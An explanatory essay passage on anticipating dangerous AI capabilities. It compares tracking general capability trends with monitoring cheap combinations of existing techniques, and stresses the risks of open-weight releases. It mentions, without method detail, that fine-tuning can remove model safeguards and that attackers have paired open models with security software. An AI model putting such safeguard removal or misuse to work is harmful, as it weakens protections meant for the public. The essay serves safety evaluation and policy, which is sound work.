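On one view, dangerous capabilities depend mainly on models' general strength, so following trends in that strength is enough to anticipate them. Computer security provides good evidence for this view, since with the same simple scaffold, Mythos Preview was far better at building exploits than earlier models. Later models also tend to do on their own what earlier models needed scaffolds for, which makes any particular scaffold less important.

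Fast general progress also makes each combination matter less. Suppose a combination is worth a tenfold increase in training compute. If ordinary progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 each year, the combination delivers that ability about two years early. If the yearly factor is 16 to 60, as MIRI estimated for recent years, the ability arrives only seven to ten months early.

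Trends, though, exist only for abilities that somebody has measured repeatedly, and they can underestimate progress. In security tasks, for instance, new models exceeded even the UK AI Security Institute's revised, faster trend. Trends also describe the best models in the tests they come from, so they may be a poor guide to what a small group can do with a cheap model.

Combining existing techniques can give dangerous abilities to people who could never train a model themselves. Training a leading model takes enormous resources, but a programmer may need only a few days to connect an existing one to other software. Most of the techniques in the survey by Davidson and colleagues cost less than 1% as much as training the model. The attackers that Britain's cyber agency described fit this pattern, since they connected existing security software to cheap open models or resold access to other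 models.

People without the skill to train a model may also struggle to discover a powerful combination, but only one person has to discover it. AutoGPT spread within weeks because anyone could download it, and a combination that worked well could spread just as quickly.

This matters most for *open-weight models*, whose parameters (weights) anyone can download. If a company runs a model on its own computers, it can watch for misuse, strengthen its safeguards after a worrying discovery or withdraw the model. It can't reliably do any of this for copies that other people hold. Users can also remove safeguards by fine-tuning, and Anthropic warned in its 2025 policy that tests of resistance to misuse might be difficult or impossible for a model with released weights to pass.

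The safety margin for an open-weight model therefore has to cover the whole time people will use it. At 0.5 jumps a year, the chance of at least one is 22% over six months and 78% over three years. Retesting can warn defenders and inform the next release, but it can't undo a release that has already happened. OpenAI's framework partly allows for this by treating a release of weights as a change that can require a new assessment, and by calling for tests with fine-tuning before the release.

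The evidence favours trends as the main guide to when the strongest models will gain a dangerous ability. For open-weight models, combinations of existing techniques deserve separate monitoring, because even a modest gain may reach many more people and cannot be withdrawn. Tracking trends and monitoring combinations need to be done together, since a combination often starts to work only when a neural network becomes good enough.

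One practical approach is to keep a list of plausible combinations that have failed so far and retry them with each important new model, including open ones. This would miss combinations nobody had thought of, and a careless retest could fail even if the combination can work. But it would take little effort and could catch cases like PAL, where an idea that had failed with one model worked with another.
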